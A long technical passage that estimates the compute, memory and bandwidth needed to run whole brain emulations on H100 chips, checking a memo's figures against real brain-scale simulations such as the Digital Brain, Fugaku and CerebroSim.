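The noise argument works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out. It is much weaker for a learning rule that is slightly too strong, because that error goes in the same direction every time and could build up over a month of work. Medical evidence suggests a similar difference. djbinder notes that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes affect memory and mood. Moderately simple neurons are therefore probably good enough for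 moment-to-moment thinking, but there is much less reason to trust simple rules for learning.

Both of the 2025 report's cases also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. These chemicals help control attention and motivation, without which an emulated researcher would not get much done. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 of them in 2008. Since they spread through the tissue, a model might only need to track their concentrations region by region, which would take little compute. But its builders would first have to find out what each one does to each type of neuron.

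### What experiments on small animals could show

Zanichelli and colleagues want to find out how much detail a model needs by first studying worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, then map the wiring and molecules of the same brain. They could build several models of that animal, each more detailed than the last, and see when adding detail stopped improving the models' predictions.

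In ZAPBench, an existing test, models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish from the preceding 10 seconds. The test is useful for ranking models but would not be enough here, because the recordings have one reading per second, too few to show individual spikes, and 30 seconds is too short to show much about long-term learning.

A model can also predict activity accurately with the wrong settings, because circuits with different settings can produce the same activity. A stricter test would use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in the living animal and check whether the model responds the same way to the same changes.

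For an emulated researcher, the most important test would be of memory. Experimenters could train a honeybee to prefer a certain odour, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation had the same preference. They could then teach the emulation something new and, a week later, compare its memory with that of living bees taught the same thing. Honeybees would suit this well because, Collins reports, their memories can last for months. The scan would kill the original bee, so the second half of the test could show only that the emulation learned like a bee, not like that particular bee.

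Nobody can run this test yet. Schons says no existing model has all the parts an emulation needs, which include wiring, neural activity, hormones and similar influences, some non-neuronal cells, and plasticity. He estimates that developing a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million. That is about a fiftieth of the cost of the chips in the smallest of the three stocks, so a government planning to use emulations in a pause would be wise to fund this work first.

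A successful insect emulation would not show how much detail a human emulation needs, because human neurons are larger and have more elaborate branches. A mouse emulation would be better evidence. If one with five-compartment neurons and a compact learning rule could learn and remember normally for weeks, the central estimate of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s would look fairly reliable. If it worked only after its builders added protein chemistry, no stock of chips that a pause could leave would be able to run a human emulation at a useful speed.

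Even a convincing human emulation might not be the kind the plan needs. Schons expects the first ones to be generic, built from data pooled from many brains, rather than copies of particular people and their memories. A generic emulation might be able to do research, but it would have no track record to justify trusting it.

### Compressing an emulation into something cheaper

A much lower figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, often appears in discussions of the brain's computing power. It comes from a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which Joe Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain at its tasks. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

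Part of the gap between this and the detailed case comes from how often each estimate counts a synapse's work. One of Carlsmith's main methods counts it only when a spike passes through, which happens about once a second or less, while the detailed case counts it 10,000 times a second. Carlsmith also estimates the compute needed to match what a brain can do, which may be less than the compute needed to copy a particular person. A program could prove theorems as well as a certain mathematician without sharing her memories, habits or values. The estimate still gives a rough idea of how much less compute an emulation might need if someone found a more efficient way to produce the same thoughts.

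The usual proposal for doing this is distillation, which means running the full emulation, recording what it does, and training an ordinary neural network to do the same. djbinder thinks the compute required depends on what the network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could replace them one by one, using the recorded spikes of each region as training data. If they had only the emulation's words and actions, they would get far less information per hour and need a much longer recording.

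djbinder guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months. A researcher needs the months. The case for trusting the result would also be weaker, because a network trained to give a person's answers is a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, though with vastly better data.

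The treaty would also restrict distillation. Training a network usually takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it. For a network that runs on 10^15 FLOP/s, a single pass through one year of recorded experience would take about 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Ten years of experience would take about 10^24 FLOP, the draft's outright limit. These figures cover only the small network's training, and the full emulation would first have to run through those years to produce the data.

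## From operations per second to a number of chips

In the central case, an emulated researcher needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and about 5 petabytes of fast memory. The number of chips this takes depends on whether compute or memory runs out first, and on how quickly a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation, with 20,000 as the central figure. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, and djbinder, the memo's author, presents their estimates as rough. The general approach of the calculation is sound, but a few steps contain mistakes, and the central figure depends on a saving that nobody has tested.

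### Three limits on the simplest kind of run

We start with the case of five compartments per neuron and no long-term learning. The run is clock-driven, meaning the program updates every synapse at every time step. Dividing what one brain needs by what one H100 supplies gives three very different numbers of chips per brain.

| Limit | One brain at human speed | One H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
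| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 67 trillion FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 27 exabytes per second | 3 terabytes per second | 9 million |

Bandwidth requires the most chips by a wide margin, so it sets the number needed. The program has to read every synapse's 16 bytes 10,000 times a second. Reading alone would take 9 million chips, and writing the three changing values back each time would raise the total to about 16 million. By Epoch AI's estimate of their combined bandwidth, all the AI chips ever shipped could read the synapses of only two such brains.

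djbinder allows for a tenfold saving from better use of data already on the chip, which would bring the count down to 900,000, but does not explain where the saving would come from. One possible source is the time that spikes take to travel. If a spike needs ten steps to reach the next neuron, a chip can load a synapse once, advance it by ten steps, and only then move on to the next. Even so, one emulation would need three times as many chips as the smallest of the three stocks contains.

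The arithmetic row uses the H100's general speed and leaves out its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply grids of numbers and give the chip its headline rating. With them, an H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, fifteen times its general speed. Tensor cores are fast because they use each number many times after loading it. That suits a language model, where one set of weights can serve many users at once. But the emulation program uses each synapse's data only for that synapse, and only once per step.

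An engineer could put the problem in a form tensor cores can process by writing the brain's wiring as a grid with a row and a column for every neuron. But only about one in 40 million of the grid's 7 × 10^21 cells would contain a synapse, so the tensor cores would spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. Running many copies of one person side by side would not help much either, because their synapses would diverge as the copies learned different things.

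### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

If a neuron fires once a second, each synapse it feeds receives a spike in only one step out of 10,000. For the rest of the time, the synapse's values drift back towards rest along known curves. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, for example, the store of transmitter x refills as

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀) × e^(−t/τ)

where x₀ is the amount left just after the last spike, t is the time since then, and τ sets how fast the store refills. An event-driven program leaves the synapse alone until the next spike arrives, then calculates x in one go. The receiving neuron still needs to know its incoming current at every step. But currents that fade at the same rate can go into a single running total for each compartment, so the program does not have to revisit the synapses to find it.

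djbinder counts about 93 operations for one of these updates. The decay curves take 75 of them, and the rest go on applying the spike, passing on the current and bookkeeping. Rounded up to 100, that compares with 80,000 operations per synapse per second in the clock-driven run. The saving on synapses is 800-fold if spikes arrive once a second, or about 270-fold if they arrive three times a second.

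The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons still need an update at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to make event-driven, since their voltages change continuously. The synapses now need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but the neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total is about 1/44 of the original.

Real chips would not achieve all of that saving. When a neuron fires, the chip must fetch data for about 2,000 target synapses scattered across memory, which AI chips do slowly. In single-chip tests of a simulator called Brian2CUDA, the speed-up for event-driven synapses was about a third of that for clock-driven ones. djbinder thinks that passing spikes between chips could reduce the saving by another factor of two to five, but no published test covers tens of thousands of chips. The memo therefore uses a saving of 10 to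 50 times, with 25 as the central value. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven updating to save a great deal, though less in a densely connected network that fires often. They say most simulation software for AI chips still lacks the functions needed for event-driven updating.

Some research chips are designed to work this way. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built from them, has 128 billion synapses, so emulating a human brain would take about 1,300 such machines.

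On AI chips, a 25-fold saving reduces the central requirement from 3 × 10^19 to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An H100 does about 130 trillion general operations a second with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, so arithmetic would require about 9,000 chips. djbinder's figure is 5,000 because the appendix counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, once as fewer operations and again as a faster chip. This mistake does not affect the final estimate, since memory now requires more chips than arithmetic.

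The saving makes the estimate more sensitive to how detailed the neurons are, because their share of the arithmetic rises from 2% in the clock-driven run to most of it in the event-driven one. If each neuron had about 22 compartments, the neurons alone would use all the 32-bit arithmetic that 20,000 H100s can do at full speed.

### Fitting the synapses into memory

Event-driven updating reduces how often the program accesses a synapse, but the synapse's data still has to be stored. Every extra byte per synapse adds 170 terabytes to the emulation, enough to fill the memory of about 2,100 H100s. The table shows how much data remains after each of djbinder's steps and adds a more cautious version of the 16-bit step.

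| Version | Bytes per synapse | Whole brain | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment case | 16 | 2.7 PB | 34,000 |
| With long-term learning | 32 | 5.4 PB | 68,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, except for learning | 26 | 4.4 PB | 55,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, djbinder's estimate | about 21 | 3.5 PB | 44,000 |
| The same, with moderate pruning | | 2 PB | 25,000 |
| The same, with aggressive pruning | | 1 PB | 12,500 |

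djbinder rounds the last three results down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000, which is how the memo arrives at its range.

Simulating learning doubles the data because each synapse needs a record of recent spikes, its calcium level, and markers for which changes should last. At 5.4 petabytes, one emulation would just about fill the fast memory of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that was among the world's fastest when Zanichelli and colleagues described it.

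Storing some values at lower precision recovers part of that space. The three values that describe a synapse's short-term state can take two bytes each instead of four, while the address of the receiving neuron still takes four, so each synapse needs 10 bytes instead of 16. The lower precision is probably safe, because living synapses are far noisier than the rounding errors.

Shortening the numbers used for learning is riskier. A 16-bit number keeps only about three decimal digits, so adding 0.0001 to a strength of 1 leaves it at exactly 1. A thousand such additions could add up to nothing, and the emulation would fail to learn anything it had to learn gradually. djbinder acknowledges that the learning data may have to stay at 32 bits. In that case the emulation needs 4.4 petabytes, or 55,000 H100s, which is outside the memo's range.

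### Deleting weak synapses

Getting from 44,000 chips to the central figure depends on pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. Many synapses are weak and a few are strong, so it is reasonable to hope that the weak ones hardly matter. djbinder suggests that removing the weakest 50% to 90% could cut memory by a factor of two to ten, but says that nobody has validated this for biophysical brain simulations. The operators would have to delete 54% of the person's synapses to fit 3.5 petabytes into 20,000 H100s, and 77% to fit it into 10,000.

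Weak synapses can still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that synapse strengths follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1. The weakest 54% of synapses would then supply 18% of a neuron's total input, and the weakest 77% would supply about 40%. Without that input, many neurons would fire at the wrong times or fall silent unless something compensated. Some of the deleted synapses might also hold recent memories, or be ones that a new memory would have strengthened.

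AI engineers prune artificial networks too, but they usually retrain them afterwards to repair the damage. Retraining an emulation would mean adjusting a person's brain until it behaved correctly, and the only good standard of correct behaviour would be the unpruned emulation. The operators would therefore need enough chips for at least one full-sized copy to find out whether smaller ones were safe. They would also have to compare the two for weeks, since damage to learning might not show up quickly.

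Until someone does this, 20,000 chips is an optimistic figure. Without pruning, the same method gives 44,000 to 55,000 H100s.

### What existing software needs

Judging by working simulators, even the unpruned figure may be too low. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) found that memory use in very large networks depends mainly on the number of connections, and that the neurons' own data is negligible. This supports treating memory capacity as the main limit. The paper also estimates that Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with 3,456 nodes of four 64-gigabyte chips each, could hold 3.5 × 10^13 connections. That is about 25 bytes per non-learning synapse. At the same rate, a human brain would need 4.3 petabytes, or 54,000 H100s, before adding any data for learning.

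The difference is partly because djbinder's first 16 bytes leave out things a real simulator has to store, such as the synapse's strength and the time a spike takes to reach it. The strength could go in the 16 bytes set aside for learning, but that would leave less room for everything else.

Another reason is the index each chip needs to look up which of its synapses a firing neuron feeds. The simplest index has an entry on every chip for every neuron in the brain. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) estimates that, for 86 billion neurons, this would take about 641 gibibytes per chip, more than eight times the memory of an H100. An emulation would need a more compact index. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) listed only the neurons that have a synapse on the given chip, which cut total memory use by 35%.

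Feng and colleagues then reduced memory use to 21.8% with a method that an emulation could not use. Their model draws its connections at random, following statistics from brain scans, so the program can regenerate the same synapses each time a neuron fires instead of storing them. A real person's synapses follow no such formula, and they change as the person learns, so an emulation has to store every synapse it includes.

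### Whether bandwidth is still a limit

djbinder concludes that event-driven updating removes the bandwidth problem. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the program read 32 bytes and write 32 back. At one spike per synapse per second, that comes to

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 64 bytes ≈ 11 petabytes per second

which is about 2,500 times less than the clock-driven run needed. At full bandwidth, about 3,600 H100s could handle it.

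But the memo also says that chips reach only 10% to 30% of their full bandwidth when the data is scattered. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that its simulation had the same problem, falling far short of its chips' rated bandwidth because sparse spikes prevented them from reading memory in long, orderly runs. The next table allows for this and covers several firing rates.

| Average firing rate | Data moved per second | H100s at 30% of full bandwidth | H100s at 10% |
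|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 11 PB | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| 3 per second | 33 PB | 36,000 | 109,000 |
| 7 per second | 76 PB | 85,000 | 254,000 |

If neurons fire once per second on average, an unpruned emulation on 44,000 to 55,000 chips has enough bandwidth. At three spikes per second, it has enough only if the software fetches scattered data efficiently. djbinder treats one per second as the basic case and three as a more conservative average, and gives a range of one to five for the cortex. Digital Twin Brain's simulation averaged seven, but that rate was not measured in a living brain. Pruning would reduce both memory use and traffic, but by djbinder's figures bandwidth would still be close to being the limiting factor.

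The learning rule could push memory traffic over the limit. For rules that track calcium, djbinder suggests saving arithmetic by updating the level 100 times a second instead of 10,000. Even at that rate, reading and rewriting one four-byte calcium value per synapse would move 136 petabytes per second, which would take the full bandwidth of 45,000 H100s even with the data in perfect order. An emulation would therefore need a rule in which calcium follows a known curve between spikes, as the transmitter store does, so that the program could skip updating it until the next spike.

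Data also has to travel between chips. Foresight Institute's summary of a 2023 talk by Michael Andregg lists memory, processors and the links between them as separate requirements, and says estimates often overlook communication. If neurons were assigned to chips at random, almost all of a neuron's 2,000 synapses would be on other chips. If each neuron spiked once per second and each message took eight bytes, each of 20,000 chips would receive about 69 gigabytes per second, more than the 50 that an H100's network link typically carries. Putting neurons that are close together in the brain on the same chip would greatly reduce this traffic, since many connections are short, as Golosio and colleagues point out.

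### Using cheaper memory

If memory capacity sets the number of chips, using ordinary server memory as well might reduce the number needed. Ordinary memory costs much less per byte than fast memory, and a typical server with eight H100s has about three times as much ordinary memory as fast memory.

The data would reach the chips too slowly. The link between an H100 and its server's ordinary memory carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of fast memory. Twenty thousand chips could fetch 1.3 petabytes per second this way, but an unpruned emulation has to read 5.4 petabytes per second even at one spike per second, so it would run at a quarter of human speed at best. If scattered access also reduced the links to 10% to 30% of their capacity, it would run at 2% to 7% of human speed.

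Existing simulators show the same trade-off. Golosio and colleagues found that moving parts of the index to ordinary memory freed space on the chips but slowed the simulation. Feng and colleagues used LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer whose nodes each have 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Putting either the synapses or the index in fast memory sped up spike delivery, and putting both there sped it up most.

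Dividing each synapse's data between the two kinds of memory seems more promising than deleting half the synapses. The markers that record which changes should last are relevant over minutes or hours, so the program could keep them in ordinary memory and fetch them only occasionally. If fast memory held only the 10 bytes of short-term state and address for each synapse, plus two bytes for its strength, all the brain's synapses would fit in about 2 petabytes of fast memory, or 26,000 H100s. This would depend on a learning rule that rarely needed the slower data, and on a low firing rate, because fewer chips also means less bandwidth.

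### Mistakes that change the answer

Four common mistakes can change the number of chips by a factor of two to nearly fifty. The table shows their effect on the clock-driven case with 32-bit numbers.

| Mistake | H100s with the mistake | H100s without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the neurons' arithmetic | 4,500 | 209,000 |
| Using tensor-core speed for arithmetic | 14,000 | 209,000 |
| Forgetting memory bandwidth | 209,000 | 9 million |
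| Leaving long-term learning out of memory capacity | 34,000 | 68,000 |

The tensor-core mistake is especially easy to miss. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their requirements with the theoretical 16-bit speed of xAI's original Colossus cluster, which was over 100 × 10^18 FLOP/s from 100,000 H100s. By that measure, the cluster could run seven human brains at once, but at the chips' general speed it could not do the arithmetic for even one clock-driven brain in real time. They do warn that actual performance may differ from such figures, and that memory and the links between chips are now the main bottlenecks.

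Using tensor-core speed also gives 14,000 H100s per brain, which is within djbinder's range of 10,000 to 40,000. The agreement is a coincidence, because the 14,000 figure is calculated from a speed that the chips cannot reach for this arithmetic, while djbinder's range is based on the memory needed to hold the synapses.

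## Checking the estimate against real brain-scale simulations

The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation is a paper calculation that nobody can test on an emulated person. But several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, or smaller networks in much finer detail. Where they measured the speed, the simulations used far more compute than would be expected from the estimate, even though the models leave out most of what an emulated researcher would need.

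### What the largest runs simulated

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented run, the Digital Brain, which simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. At those speeds, simulating a year of brain activity would have taken 65 to 119 years.

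The model is much simpler than the one djbinder's estimate assumes. Its time step is one millisecond, ten times longer. Its synapses don't change through learning, and its spikes arrive without the delays of a real brain. Neurons in the cortex receive 1,000 inputs on average, and those in the cerebellum, which make up 80% of the total, receive 100. These averages add up to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published number of synapses, probably because each connection acts through two types of receptor and the researchers counted both. The published number is 28% of the 170 trillion synapses in djbinder's estimate, or 14% if each connection should count once.

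The Digital Brain comes closer than the other runs to representing a particular person, because the researchers built it from brain scans of one of the paper's authors. But the scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and a typical cube of cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons. The scans indicate roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, and the program drew individual connections at random to match those strengths. It drew the strengths of the synapses from distributions that the researchers tuned until the model's activity resembled the person's scans.

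When the person was at rest, the correlation between the model's activity and the brain scans was 0.93. This is weak evidence that the model resembles the person's brain, because the researchers had tuned the model to those same signals. When the person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, the correlation averaged 0.53, even though the researchers had worked out the input to the model's visual area from the person's brain activity. Another random network with the same statistics would presumably do about as well, and neither network would contain any of the person's memories.

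The most detailed large run simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and used 145,728 of the machine's nodes. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that each simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told the site that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. According to the developers of Neulite, the program behind the run, the neurons follow a standard "perisomatic" model, in which the active ion channels are at the cell body and the branches conduct passively.

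Arkhipov listed plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input as missing. He thought a model of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but stressed that its size would not make it complete or accurate.

CerebroSim, from September 2026, is the newest human-scale run and has the most synapses. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. LineShine was still the world's fastest supercomputer in November, according to People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026). The model includes signal delays, but Feng and colleagues left out synaptic learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They generated the wiring from statistics based on brain scans, so CerebroSim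 is not a copy of any particular person's brain either.

RIKEN, the research institute that helped develop Fugaku, ran an earlier simulation at nearly this scale in 2022, with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. RIKEN describes it as the first human-scale simulation.

### What a simulated year costs

Multiplying the number of processors by the slowdown gives the computing needed for one simulated year. The table includes an older run on Japan's K computer. *Digital Twin Brain*, the technical paper on the Digital Brain, lists that run among its predecessors.

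| Run | Processors | Times slower than life | Cost of one simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 6 billion neurons | 63,504 nodes | 322 | 20 million node-years |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | 0.9 to 1.7 million GPU-years |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 | up to 4.7 million node-years |
| CerebroSim | 18,432 nodes | not reported | unknown |

The compute CerebroSim needs per simulated year can't be calculated because Feng and colleagues report how long the run took, 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, but not how much brain activity it covered. Signal delays in the model average 76 steps, which would be realistic if each step is a tenth of a millisecond but far too long if each is a full millisecond. That suggests the step is short, but the number of steps the program ran is still unknown. If the run covered one second of activity, a simulated year would take 53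 million node-years. If it covered a hundred seconds, a simulated year would take about half a million.

The Digital Brain is therefore the best test of the estimate, though its GPUs were much weaker than H100s. An H100 has about three times the memory bandwidth, seven times the general arithmetic and eight times the network capacity. The least demanding run, at seven spikes a second, would have taken roughly 110,000 to 300,000 H100-years per simulated year, depending on which of these three differences matters most.

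That covers only 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses need about nine times as much hardware, so 170 trillion would need about 3.4 times as much. That comes to between 400,000 and 1 million H100-years per simulated year, or about double that if the model has only 23.9 trillion connections. By djbinder's central estimate, an emulation at human speed needs 20,000 H100s, or 20,000 H100-years per simulated year. The figure scaled up from the measured simulation is 20 to 50 times higher, even though that simulation has no learning and uses a coarser time step.

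The Digital Brain's neurons fired more often than the one spike a second that djbinder uses as the base case, but this explains little of the gap. Raising the rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second more than quadrupled the number of spikes but less than doubled the running time. Extending the trend down to one spike a second gives a slowdown factor of about 55 instead of 65. Most of the running time was evidently spent on work that event-driven updating would not avoid, because the program had to do it at every step however few neurons fired. This work probably included starting messages and waiting for the slowest chip.

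Wang and Aimone (2024) are more optimistic in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, their commentary on the Digital Brain. They argue that the largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse, because the Digital Brain run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses with about a tenth of such a machine's computing power. But that comparison ignores speed. A machine ten times larger, simulating ten times as many synapses, would probably still run at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

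The mouse run tests a different part of the estimate, the cost of detailed neurons. Feng and colleagues quote its speed as an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). Over 32 seconds, that comes to

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP

for each neuron per simulated second. A neuron with five compartments needs 3.45 million in djbinder's calculation, about 7,500 times less. Having hundreds of compartments instead of five would explain perhaps a hundredfold of the difference. The rest may come from richer ion channels and from solving the equations for all the compartments together.

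At the mouse run's rate of compute per neuron, the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 40% of the general arithmetic capacity of all the world's AI chips. This supports the earlier conclusion that a human emulation is practical only if a few compartments per neuron are enough.

### Why the processors achieve so little

CerebroSim sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1% of its nodes' combined peak of 2,223 petaFLOP/s. The mouse run reached a little under 2% of Fugaku's speed. These machines run much closer to their peak on work that suits them. LineShine reached 2,198 petaFLOP/s on the test that ranks supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). That is about 80% of the whole machine's peak.

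That test uses each number many times once it reaches the processor, whereas a spike requires only a few additions at each of its scattered targets. *Digital Twin Brain* measured the effect on individual GPUs with a theoretical maximum of 9 trillion operations a second. While adding up incoming spikes, each GPU did 2 to 3 billion a second, about 0.03% of the maximum. The most efficient step reached less than 2%.

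Communication between processors is just as much of a problem. In CerebroSim, each of 295,000 processes had to send spikes to 19,000 others on average, in messages of about 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Some brain regions also fire more and have more connections than others, which overloads some processes and leaves others idle.

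The brain's wiring causes much of this trouble. *Digital Twin Brain* compared its usual network with an artificial one that had the same number of neurons and synapses, but in which each cube of tissue connected only to two neighbours. The artificial network ran much faster. An earlier simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, ran slightly faster than real time on 1,280 processors. The cerebellum has a regular, repeating structure, and each of its neurons has few synapses. The cortex has neither advantage, and an emulation cannot rearrange a person's connections to suit the computer's network.

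Smaller models have the same problem. Bossard and colleagues cite a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, that takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity. If it uses all the cores, it runs more than 90 times slower than real time.

Low efficiency is a serious problem for the 20,000-chip figure. With event-driven updating, djbinder's central case needs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Twenty thousand H100s could supply that only by running at nearly half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 90% of their peak in 32-bit. In 32-bit arithmetic at CerebroSim's efficiency, the same work would take 1.6 million chips.

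That is probably too pessimistic. djbinder's calculation already allows for some inefficiency, and LineShine's peak probably includes its matrix-multiplication circuits, which the H100's general speed excludes. Still, the answer is close to the 400,000 to 1 million H100s implied by the Digital Brain's running time.

### Regenerating synapses from a seed

CerebroSim uses its idle arithmetic capacity to compute synapses instead of storing them. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim combines the neuron's identity with a few other numbers to make a seed. From this seed it regenerates the neuron's targets, synapse strengths and signal delays, then discards them after use.

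In a test on a small part of the brain, storing the synapses took about three times as much memory as regenerating them.

An emulation of a particular person could not save memory this way, because no short seed would produce that person's wiring. A generic emulation might start with random wiring, but it would have to record every change as it learned. After months of work, those records could cover a large share of its synapses.

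The threefold difference also gives a rough idea of how much memory working software would need to store synapses. Even with regeneration, the whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of fast and ordinary memory. If the model filled between half and all of that, storing its synapses would have taken 4 to 8 petabytes, or 40 to 80 bytes per synapse. That is more than the 32 bytes djbinder allows for a synapse that learns, even though the model's synapses cannot learn. The Digital Brain stored its synapses in only 224 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 5 bytes for each one counted, but it kept little more than an address, a type and a strength for each.

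### How far better software could close the gap

Simulation software has become much more efficient on the same hardware. An early run on the K computer used 82,944 nodes for 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 11.1 trillion synapses. A later run on the same machine used 63,504 nodes for 322 seconds to simulate 24.5 trillion synapses. The node time per synapse fell by a factor of 22. Some of that gain came from the later model, which connected neurons according to the distance between them and so probably reduced long-range communication. An emulation could benefit similarly from the brain's many short connections.

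More recent gains are smaller but still useful. Feng and colleagues sent spikes only to the processes that needed them, instead of broadcasting every spike to all of them. This, combined with using signal delays to send some spikes early, made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times faster. Lu and colleagues put strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which halved the heaviest traffic between any two GPUs. Neulite's original core was optimised for Fugaku's CPUs, so its developers have written a new version for GPUs, according to an abstract from the CNS 2026 conference.

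Another tenfold improvement therefore seems plausible. It would cut the measured requirement to between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s per emulation, close to the 44,000 to 55,000 that an unpruned emulation needs for memory alone. Better scheduling and messaging software could not reduce the number much further, because the synapses would still take up the same memory. Reaching 20,000 would also require safely deleting about half the synapses or moving part of their data to slower memory. Until someone demonstrates the tenfold improvement, several hundred thousand H100s per emulation is the better estimate with present methods.

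Learning could push the compute requirement back up. Wang and Aimone expect learning and realistic dendrites to add greatly to the compute needed, and think they may eventually make neurons take more compute than synapses. They also point out that each living synapse is its own source of randomness, which none of djbinder's calculations include. Simulating that randomness in an event-driven program might add only a few operations per spike, but no large simulation has included it.

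No simulation has yet combined human scale with stored individual wiring, learning and a speed anywhere near real time, and no one has shown that such a model would stay stable for long. The Digital Brain's published timings come from a simulation of four seconds. Its one-millisecond steps produced errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages within one second, and Lu and colleagues found that the errors tend to grow in longer runs. They considered this acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. An emulated researcher would have to think coherently for months, so its operators would probably need the shorter steps that djbinder assumes, which would mean up to ten times as many neuron updates per simulated second.

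## Running copies faster or running more of them

The same chips can run a few emulations quickly or more of them slowly. How much speed is gained by running fewer copies depends on which of the chips' resources runs out first.

If arithmetic or memory bandwidth runs out first, doubling the speed of every copy halves the number the stock can run, because each copy does twice as much work per second and so needs twice as many chips. If memory capacity runs out first, the copies can run somewhat faster without reducing their number, because chips whose memory is full of synapses are still idle for part of every second.

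One line covers both cases:

Chips per copy = M or W × s, whichever is larger

M is the number of chips needed to hold the synapses, W is the number needed to do the computation at human speed, and s is the real-time factor. Running a copy faster takes no extra chips until s reaches M ÷ W. Suppose M is 20,000, W is 5,000 and the operators have 160,000 chips.

| Speed | Chips per copy | Copies | Emulation-years per year |
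|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,000 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 2 | 32 |

Running these copies at less than four times human speed would waste the chips. Above four times, total output stays the same at best, and in practice it falls, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for each other. The value of W in this example is favourable, as the bandwidth figures below show.

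### The time-step budget

djbinder's ceiling of about five times human speed comes from the time available for each step of the simulation. A step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, or 100 microseconds. At N times human speed, the machine has 100 ÷ N microseconds to update the neurons, fetch the synapses that received spikes, and pass new spikes between chips.

With 20,000 chips per emulation, each chip looks after 4.3 million neurons. Updating a five-compartment neuron for one step takes 345 operations, and an H100 does 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the neurons alone take

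4.3 million × 345 ÷ 130 trillion ≈ 11 microseconds

In 32-bit arithmetic they take 22. The table shows how much of each step remains for everything else.

| Speed | Microseconds per step | Left over, 16-bit | Left over, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 89 | 78 |
| 2 | 50 | 39 | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | none |
| 10 | 10 | none | none |
| 100 | 1 | none | none |

djbinder considers 9 microseconds enough for the synapses and the network, which is how the memo arrives at five. But djbinder also notes that 16-bit numbers are too coarse for a neuron close to its firing threshold. If the neurons need 32-bit arithmetic throughout, five times human speed is out of reach before a single spike has moved.

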